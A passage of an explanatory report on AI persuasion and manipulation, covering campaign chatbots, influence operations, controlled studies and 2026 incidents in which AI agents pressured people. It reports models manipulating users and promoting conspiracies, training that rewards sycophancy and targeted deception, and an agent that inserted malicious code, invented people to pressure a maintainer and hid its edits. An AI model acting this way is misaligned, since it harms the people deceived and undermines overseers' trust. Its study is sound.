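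Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, calls the experimental set-ups "quite contrived". But Linch thinks experiments may understate what models can do, because practical and ethical limits stop researchers from getting the most persuasive behaviour out of them.

Tadepalli argues that persuasion in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world. People who join a study have agreed to pay attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Tadepalli's claim covers only messages and posts, not an AI that controls what a platform recommends. Such an AI might influence people even if nobody agreed to talk to it.

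If getting people's attention is the only obstacle to AI persuasion outside experiments, AI will become more influential as people talk to it more. If the people in experiments are also unusually easy to persuade, AI will have less effect on others even when they listen. The UK AI Security Institute says it is unclear to what extent people would choose to hold long, fact-heavy conversations with an AI.

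### Campaign chatbots that text voters

During the 2026 US elections, some campaigns used AI for the kind of typed conversation that had worked in experiments. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds.

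Before an April election to Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. It texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 (about 0.9 per cent) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but the group gave no comparison with similar voters who received no texts, so her win doesn't show that the chatbot helped.

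Other reply rates are similar. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every 100 texts. The 5 to 10 per cent may include people who replied only to ask the firm to stop. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

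Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and gets the replies that Tadepalli describes. Suppose also that a conversation moves a person 10 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as in the experiments, and that nobody else moves.

| Who moves 10 points | Number of people | Average shift across all 100,000, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of those who reply | 170 | 0.017 |
| 20 per cent of those who reply | 340 | 0.034 |
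| Everyone who replies | 1,700 | 0.17 |
| Everyone, as if all had joined an experiment | 100,000 | 10 |

The AI is equally persuasive in every row, but its average effect is about 300 to 600 times smaller when only the long conversations count. The true effect could be even smaller, because many of the people who reply may already support the candidate, so their support can't increase much, and others may reply because they enjoy an argument.

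### What it costs to persuade a voter

Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most AI experiments measure only the second. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to put a price on both steps together. They estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each person it persuades, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. (Simon, citing the journal version, gives the upper figure as $75.)

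An experiment on 5,198 people tested whether a chatbot or a three-minute video of a teacher could raise support for cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and by about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then worked out what it would cost to get people to watch an online advert or talk to a chatbot. For the chatbot, they bought adverts from Meta, the owner of Facebook, and priced conversations on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

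| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot seems cheaper than the video advert mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect in real life, while the advert would keep only 1 per cent. People in the experiment had to watch the advert and were told to pay attention, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of its effect would survive in real life. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. The researchers used the lowest answer because campaigns usually have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate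 persuasion. With the median answer, the advert would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than the chatbot.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited through Prolific engaged with it more willingly than people who came from Meta. They also measured support for a policy, not votes. But they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may persuade better. The estimate therefore doesn't settle which method is cheaper.

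Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote to the chatbot at least twice, which matches the reply rate in Wisconsin. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the advert reached 130 million American adults, it would persuade about 57,000 of them. At the same 5-point effect, the 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin would have persuaded about 500 people.

### AI-made adverts and the polls

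Campaigns spent far more on adverts made with AI than on chatbots that talk to voters. By early September, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) had identified at least 164 political adverts that campaigns had generated or enhanced with AI. Spending on AI adverts reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the adverts. More than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

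Tadepalli uses these adverts to test whether AI persuasion works. If they had changed many minds, the Republicans should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli adds that the campaigns admitted the adverts were not very effective.

The polling error is weak evidence about AI persuasion, however, because an advert can't hold a conversation with the viewer. In one of the best-known AI adverts of 2026, AI generated a video of the Republican senator John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic rival (Deseret News, 2026), but supplied none of the argument.

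AI-made adverts also accounted for less than 3 per cent of spending on political adverts, which Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put at more than $7 billion by late October. Vargiu and Nai estimate that all political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. If they are right, polls that miss by four points could not reveal the effect of so small a share.

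Other things changed at the same time. In the last two full weeks of October, pro-Democratic groups paid for 93 per cent of Senate advertising in Georgia and 84 per cent in North Carolina. Their share also rose in Ohio and Texas, though it fell sharply in South Carolina. The polls may have been wrong for reasons unrelated to advertising, such as a wrong guess about who would vote. And an advert that had worked in August would already have affected the October polls, so it would not explain their error.

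Above all, there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how the same states would have voted without the AI adverts. The Democrats might have won by slightly more. The result makes a very large late effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

### Influence operations

Governments that run secret propaganda campaigns have strong motives to use persuasive AI and few scruples about how they use it. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the use of ChatGPT by operations run from countries including Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that the first report covered five operations and that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads, and none had gained a real audience. Many of the operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

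This record counts against the idea that any group with a chatbot can sway a foreign public. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and the most successful ones may be the hardest to catch. Its first report also described models from 2024, which operators used mainly to produce posts and comments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite more recent reports of covert operations that hold conversations with the public.

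Tadepalli's other example is a network of hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that a comment from an unknown account ever changed anyone's mind. That is plausible, but it is only an impression. Even if no single comment persuades them, readers might come away thinking that the opinion is common.

### The secret test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They used anonymous accounts run by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds more often than about 98 per cent of the forum's human users.

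The study was a serious ethical failure. The forum's users had not consented and could not withdraw, because they didn't know they were in a study. The AI also falsely claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Some readers may have replied with their own painful experiences, believing that they were talking to someone who shared them. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

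Linch agrees that the study was unethical but thinks its deceptions made it more realistic, because anyone using AI to seize power would probably lie too. Linch also thinks how easily the AI lied matters more than its exact rank. But because of the lies, the test can't show how persuasive the arguments were by themselves. A reader persuaded by an AI posing as a trauma counsellor may have been responding to the false expertise.

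Linch also contrasts the Reddit result with a test by OpenAI, in which GPT-4o ranked at only about the 78th percentile on arguments of the same kind. This could mean that laboratory tests understate AI's abilities, but the results may also differ because OpenAI asked contractors to rate the arguments, whereas the Reddit test looked at whether people changed their minds. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's method because ratings of how persuasive a message seems are a poor guide to its effect.

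The Reddit test is still the best evidence that AI can persuade people who are not being paid to listen. It doesn't show whether AI can get people's attention, since everyone who posts on that forum has asked for counter-arguments and probably reads them. These users may also be more willing than most people to change their minds.

### People who already ask chatbots about politics

A campaign has to find strangers who will talk to its chatbot, but many people already discuss politics with general assistants such as ChatGPT. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these exchanges can shift people's views. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions a week. The estimate comes from an AI-marketing company working for a public relations firm, so it may not be impartial. If it is roughly right, chatbots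 answer over twenty times as many political questions in a week as Vector Political had conversations in half a year.

A poll described in Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) found that 15 per cent of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 62 per cent planned to use Google search, which now often shows an AI summary above its results. About a third of the voters trusted information from candidates more than information from AI, and another third trusted neither.

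People who ask a chatbot for advice are already paying attention to it, so we can learn little about them from the low reply rates to campaign texts. But an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to promote a candidate, and it may influence voters only by mistake. Matt Lusty, a political consultant, told Deseret News that he asked ChatGPT in 2024 whom a "MAGA Republican" should vote for. It recommended a candidate because, it wrongly said, Donald Trump had endorsed them.

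If a developer or a misaligned model deliberately slanted an assistant's answers, the slant would reach everyone who asked. A misaligned AI might gain most by persuading a few well-placed people, who may already consult an assistant every day.

Regular use could also renew an effect that would otherwise fade. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. But repeated contact can irritate people. A voter in Cleveland getting up to five political texts a day told NPR that they made her "super, super annoyed". People may respond differently to contact they choose than to contact a campaign forces on them, and there is no good field evidence on either.

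### Field experiments that could settle it

The most obvious field experiment, texting one large random group of voters and comparing it with another left alone, would almost certainly fail to detect an effect. If the average effect were 0.034 points, as in the illustration, and people's views varied by a typical amount for a 100-point scale (a standard deviation of 30), the researchers would need about 12 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. For the same reason, election results are unlikely to show whether campaign chatbots work.

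A better design would randomise people after they reply. Researchers would text voters before a vote on a local ballot measure, tell them they would be talking to an AI, and invite questions. They would randomly assign those who replied to an AI that argued about the measure or to one that explained only how and where to vote. The first AI would argue for the measure with half of its group and against it with the other half, to avoid tipping the result. Some weeks later, the researchers would use a separate survey to ask both groups what they thought of the measure and how they had voted.

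To detect a shift of 2 points, the survey would need about 3,500 answers from each group. If 1.7 per cent of voters replied to the text and half of those later completed the survey, the researchers would have to text a little over 800,000 people, which is fewer than Defend Our Courts texted in Wisconsin.

If the voters who replied changed their views about as much as people do in laboratory experiments, Simon would be right that attention is the main obstacle. If their views barely changed, that would support Tadepalli's view that volunteers in experiments are unusually easy to persuade.

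To study people who use AI every day, researchers could recruit existing users of an assistant and tell them that, for six months, it would favour one side on some subjects. The researchers would choose the subjects at random for each person, without saying which they were. At the end, they would compare each user's views on the slanted subjects with other users' views on the same subjects, and then reveal the slant. The warning might make people more suspicious, so the experiment could underestimate the influence of an assistant that gave no warning.

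## Whether AI systems manipulate people, and why they would

The experiments described so far measured how much AI changes people's minds, but mostly did not test whether it did so fairly. Manipulation raises three separate questions: whether AI models can manipulate people when told to, whether they do it unasked, and whether it works. A model may write a guilt trip only when asked, and even constant guilt trips may only annoy people. *Propensity* is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and *efficacy* is how much those tactics change people's beliefs or actions.

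### How often a model manipulates

In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). About a third of the participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a covert goal and was told to pursue it with particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version that had the covert goal but no instructions to manipulate. The rest, the control group, turned over static information cards instead of talking to an AI. The cards were also one-sided, so the study compared two kinds of biased information.

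In the policy experiments, the AI argued for or against a national policy, and participants could then sign a petition and donate part of their roughly £3 bonus. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a small bonus on their decision. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional, which the researchers explained afterwards.

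The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, vilifying other people, false promises, false urgency and making someone doubt their own perception. They checked a second AI model's judgements against those of human raters, then used it to search for these tactics in the policy conversations. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent from the version with only a covert goal. The most common were appeals to fear, vilifying other people and appeals to guilt.

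The 8.8 per cent figure shows that a model told only to persuade will sometimes manipulate people, even though the researchers had also told it not to deceive anyone. A company that instructs its chatbot to sell a product might therefore get some manipulation it didn't ask for. The figure does not show how often Gemini manipulates people who simply ask it a question, because the researchers told every version of the model they tested to win the participant over.

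A low rate per reply can still affect many conversations. If the tactics occurred independently of each other, a conversation with five AI replies would have a 37 per cent chance of containing at least one tactic at the lower rate, and 84 per cent at the higher rate. The tactics probably cluster in some conversations, so the real shares would be smaller.

### Whether the tactics work

Both versions of the AI often influenced people more than the cards did, but the results depended on the subject:

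| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hold their view more strongly | Both versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the one told to manipulate did best | The version with only a covert goal did worse than the cards |
| People change sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Only the version told to manipulate beat the cards |
| People agree to a further step, such as signing a petition | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
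| People commit money | No clear difference | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |

The public policy column is the most informative because the researchers counted the tactics there. The version told to manipulate used them in more than three times as many replies but was no more successful. Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to change their beliefs and actions in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it vilified others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations, and the AI may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

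The weak results in health may be due to Gemini's safeguards on medical topics, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other customers. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries in most comparisons. On health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action even though their beliefs had strengthened less.

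A smaller experiment also found that adding psychological tactics made little difference. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that didn't exist or a habit of blaming oneself. One AI assistant tried to help, a second secretly aimed to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

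People using either manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of the financial decisions. The paper gives two figures for the helpful assistant, 28.3 and 35.8 per cent. In the personal conflicts, people switched in 42.3 per cent of decisions with the hidden aim alone, 41.5 per cent with the added tactics and 12.8 per cent with the helpful assistant.

The tactics may also have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 13 per cent of participants who used the second assistant mentioned signs of ulterior motives without being asked, compared with 29 per cent of those who used the third. Most participants noticed nothing, and more than three quarters found the manipulative assistants helpful.

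The decisions were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by choosing badly, and they had little information beyond what the assistant told them. People spending their own savings might check more carefully. Still, both studies suggest that an AI trying to gain influence would get little from threats and guilt trips. It would do better to hide its goal and choose carefully what to mention, which is also much harder to detect.

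### Lies, half-truths and corrections

AI can also persuade people by lying outright. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. Almost all the theories were false. Across four experiments, they varied the model and its instructions, and measured belief before and after on a scale from 0 to 100.

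| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory, in points | Change when it argued against, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the truth had no consistent advantage unless the researchers had told GPT-4o to be accurate. It did have an advantage among the largest changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, but only 7 per cent did when it argued in favour. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade.

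GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations, with or without OpenAI's ordinary safeguards. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in only about a fifth of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three recent models mostly followed the instruction. When promoting a theory, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 made false claims more than 80 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 41 per cent of the time. How readily a model misleads people therefore depends on its developer's choices, and a more capable model is not necessarily more or less likely to do so.

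Instructing the AI to be accurate reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by more than half, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64 per cent of its earlier effect, mainly through *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Checking each claim separately would not catch this. For example, an AI could truthfully report that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens and leave out that nothing connects them to the event in question.

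These results seem to conflict with the large British study, in which telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Lying probably helps most when the facts are against the persuader. A supporter of rail nationalisation has plenty of true arguments to use, but someone promoting a false conspiracy theory soon runs out of them. An AI hiding its aims could also have the facts against it if people asked it directly what it was doing.

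Corrections worked very well. After the conversations promoting a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to below its original level. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. But the correction came immediately and addressed claims already known to be false. Outside an experiment, people who could correct the claims might not know that the conversation had taken place.

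People were also reluctant to repeat in public what the AI had led them to believe. In the fourth experiment, they wrote social media posts about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to post them. When the AI had argued against the theory, the proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok had argued for it, the proportion rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. This would be a serious obstacle for an AI that needed people to spread its message, even if many of them privately believed it.

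### How training on approval can reward manipulation

In all of these experiments, somebody gave the AI a reason to mislead people. Training could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Developers often improve a model by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries different behaviours and training makes the ones with high scores more common. If the scores come from users' approval, the process goes roughly like this:

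1. The model writes replies to many users, and some replies happen to be more flattering than others.
2. Users rate the replies, for instance with a thumbs up or down.
3. Training adjusts the model so that it writes more replies like the ones with high ratings.
4. The adjusted model talks to users again, and the cycle repeats.

Training on user ratings can produce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Suppose users ask whether to leave their jobs and open a restaurant. An honest reply that points out gaps in the plan gets a thumbs up from 60 users in 100, while a reply that praises their courage gets one from 75. Training on these ratings then favours praise. The rating records only how the user felt when they read the reply, even if the restaurant fails a year later.

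Manipulation can follow from the same process, because a model can raise its ratings by giving better answers or by changing the person who rates them. It might claim to have booked a table when the booking failed, and receive its rating before the user reaches the restaurant. It might also encourage a lonely user to distrust friends who criticise the model. This can happen without the model wanting anything, if such behaviour occurs often enough during training for the higher ratings to reinforce it.

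*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) was an early test of this idea. It trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose a manipulative reply raises the rating by 0.5 with a vulnerable user and lowers it by 0.3 with anyone else. If the model manipulated everyone, its average rating would fall by 0.284. If it manipulated only the vulnerable 2 per cent, its average would rise by 0.01, and training can accumulate gains this small over millions of conversations. A developer who tested the model on typical users would not see the manipulation.

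A milder case occurred among real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people excessively and endorsed bad ideas. The company later said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training had weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. It had not specifically tested for sycophancy before the release. The episode showed that training on user approval can push a commercial model towards flattery, but not that the model had learned to single out vulnerable people.

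More recent results suggest that users' ratings still sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the AI as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. Researchers at Anthropic found that users give higher ratings to conversations that could weaken their judgement. But Sabour and colleagues found that people making financial decisions were somewhat more likely to call the honest assistant helpful than the manipulative ones. User approval therefore doesn't always favour manipulation, and developers can combine it with other signals, but it is a poor safeguard against manipulation.

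### Agents that pressured people unasked

AI models increasingly work as *agents*, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks instead of only answering questions. A person can be an obstacle to an agent finishing its task. In two well-documented cases in 2026, agents pressured people to get past such an obstacle.

The first became public in February, when a volunteer who maintains Matplotlib, a widely used charting program, rejected a code change from an AI agent. The project requires that a person who understands the change be involved. The agent then published an article attacking the volunteer's character, according to the volunteer's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The volunteer saw the article as an attempt to shame them into accepting the code. The agent's operator later came forward. People who run such agents often give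 them a personality when they set them up, so the agent's aggression may partly reflect its operator's choices.

In the second case, the agents' instructions are better known. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

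Nearly all of the unauthorised actions came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which took them in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. The news site The Record reported that, according to AISI, earlier cases of deception by AI agents had been aimed at automated graders, not people.

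The conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, given the agents internet access, and never told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. But the mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because an agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

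Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was part of the exercise, not a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained its actions. They restarted the task in a simulation, from the point just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information to its notes indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the task. When they then explicitly told it not to attack, it still did in 3 of 25 runs.

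Its reasoning was also biased. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found in its answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They suspect that training favoured finishing tasks, much as training on ratings can favour flattery. However, they didn't have the details of Anthropic's training, and they describe their evidence as indirect.

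Other models did similar things less often. In 100 simulated hacking challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and six other models in between 0 and 8 per cent. These figures include attacks that put no pressure on a person, and they may not show how the models would act on a real network. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning fake results. Anthropic's newer models almost never attacked, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their behaviour.

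### Overzealous work or a pursuit of power

An agent that deceives a maintainer may simply be overzealous about its task, or it may be using the task to gain influence for other ends. A single incident can look the same in both cases. Suppose an agent has to get a building design approved and invents a deadline to hurry the inspector. To find out why, the company could change the circumstances and see what the agent does next:

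| Change | An overzealous agent would | An agent seeking power would |
|---|---|---|
| An easy and honest way to get approval becomes available | Use it and leave the inspector alone | Use it, but keep trying to win the inspector's trust |
| The company cancels the project | Stop, because it has nothing left to achieve | Try to keep the access and contacts it has gained |
| The agent gets an unrelated task | Put pressure on whoever stands in the way of the new task | Return to the people and systems that give it most influence |
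| More access would mean a worse design | Give up the access | Sometimes accept the worse design |

The AISI incident mostly fits overzealous work. The agents' unauthorised actions served the challenge, and nothing in AISI's account suggests that they wanted access for its own sake. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with accounts that later agents found and used. The messages were meant for agents working on the same challenge, so helping them was another way to solve it. A power-seeking AI might also build up resources for others to use, and it would have been much more worrying if the agent had prepared accounts for use after the challenge was over.

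These tests would become less reliable with longer tasks and more capable agents. Money, contacts and access are useful for almost any large goal, so an overzealous agent with a year to increase a company's sales might gather as much influence as one whose goal was power. The difference might appear only when the company asked for everything back. An agent whose goal was power might also recognise the tests and behave well until they ended. Passing them is therefore weak evidence that an agent is harmless. If an agent kept hidden access after a project ended, that would be strong evidence that it was dangerous.

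Records of ordinary work would be harder for an agent to prepare for. Companies could collect cases of agents manipulating people and check whether each deception helped with the task. If the agents were only overzealous, the aims of their deceptions would vary with their tasks. Overzealousness would be a poor explanation if agents doing accounts, writing software and answering customers all tended to mislead people in ways that gave AI systems more access, even when this made their work worse.

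These incidents are not good evidence that agents seek power. But overzealous agents could still take control away from people. If a company told its agents to keep customers from leaving, and the agents learned that guilt and false warnings worked, customers would lose some control over their own choices even though no agent was aiming for that. This would be much closer to Christiano's account of systems that pursue a measurable goal too well.

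## Whether personal reliance on AI weakens people's own judgement

Many people ask AI about their health, work and relationships, and most of them seem to take its advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, including 62 per cent of those with very severe problems. But 59.5 per cent of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies said the same, so part of the high figure probably comes from small suggestions that anyone might take up.

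Following an AI's advice doesn't by itself weaken people's judgement, but it could help the AI gain control over them if they stop weighing the advice or can no longer manage without it.

### What 1.5 million conversations showed

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment.

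They defined three ways in which a conversation could distort a person's judgement, and illustrated them with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

- *Beliefs.* The AI convinces the person that the forest is only scrubland.
- *Value judgements.* The person knows what the forest is like, but the AI pressures them into ranking economic needs above it, which is not what they really think.
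- *Actions.* The person asks the AI to write their comment on the project and submits it, although it doesn't express their position.

In each case the person is disempowered in one situation, which is narrower than losing the ability to direct their own life. Someone who submits a bad comment could still write a better one next time.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each distortion. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

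| Distortion | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

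A rate of 0.076 per cent is about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The number of people involved could be smaller, since one troubled user might have several in a day. The estimate also depends on other chatbots and their users behaving as Claude and its users did that week.

### Potential and actual harm

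A conversation has *potential* for distortion if it could mislead someone or replace their judgement with the AI's. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and explains the illness to them. A good doctor doesn't override what the patient wants, but could easily do so.

The researchers counted distortion as actual only if the conversation showed signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the AI had drafted. Some users wrote "It wasn't me" after sending such a message. The researchers looked for these signs in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential for distortion, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 doesn't give the share of severe cases that led to harm.

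The AI often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already suspected, and seldom by making things up. Some users thought that colleagues or intelligence services were watching them, and the AI answered with words like "CONFIRMED". In most of the groups of similar conversations that the researchers examined, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Some users then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most of those who had adopted a false belief showed no regret. These cases are closer to passive loss of control than to an AI taking over, because the AI helped users believe false things but did not achieve any aim of its own.

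The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with about 5 per cent of those about health or society and less than 1 per cent of those about software. In conversations about relationships, the AI called partners "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. It also wrote romantic messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them.

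Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but below average when they showed signs of distorted actions. People apparently notice that they have sent an embarrassing message sooner than they notice a false belief, which is another problem with training models on approval.

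The researchers also studied more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with potential for distortion became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models had changed, people had become more willing to confide in them, or different people had started leaving ratings.

### What single conversations leave out

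The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because transcripts usually end before the consequences appear. Someone who sends a message the AI wrote and loses a friend over it may never tell the AI. However, the rating model also wrongly flagged some conversations as showing users submitting to the AI, when the user was the master and the AI was the servant.

The study also can't show dependence developing, because it didn't follow users from one conversation to the next. Suppose someone asks Claude every morning how to plan the day and every evening how to answer their sister. Each conversation would look harmless, even if after a year the person could no longer do either without help.

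Finally, there was no comparison with people who didn't use AI. Without AI, a man who believes his neighbours are spying on him might have found the same encouragement on an internet forum, or a friend might have talked him out of it. To find out what difference the AI makes, researchers have to assign people to use different kinds of AI and follow them over time.

### Trials of emotional attachment

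OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran an early trial of this kind, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

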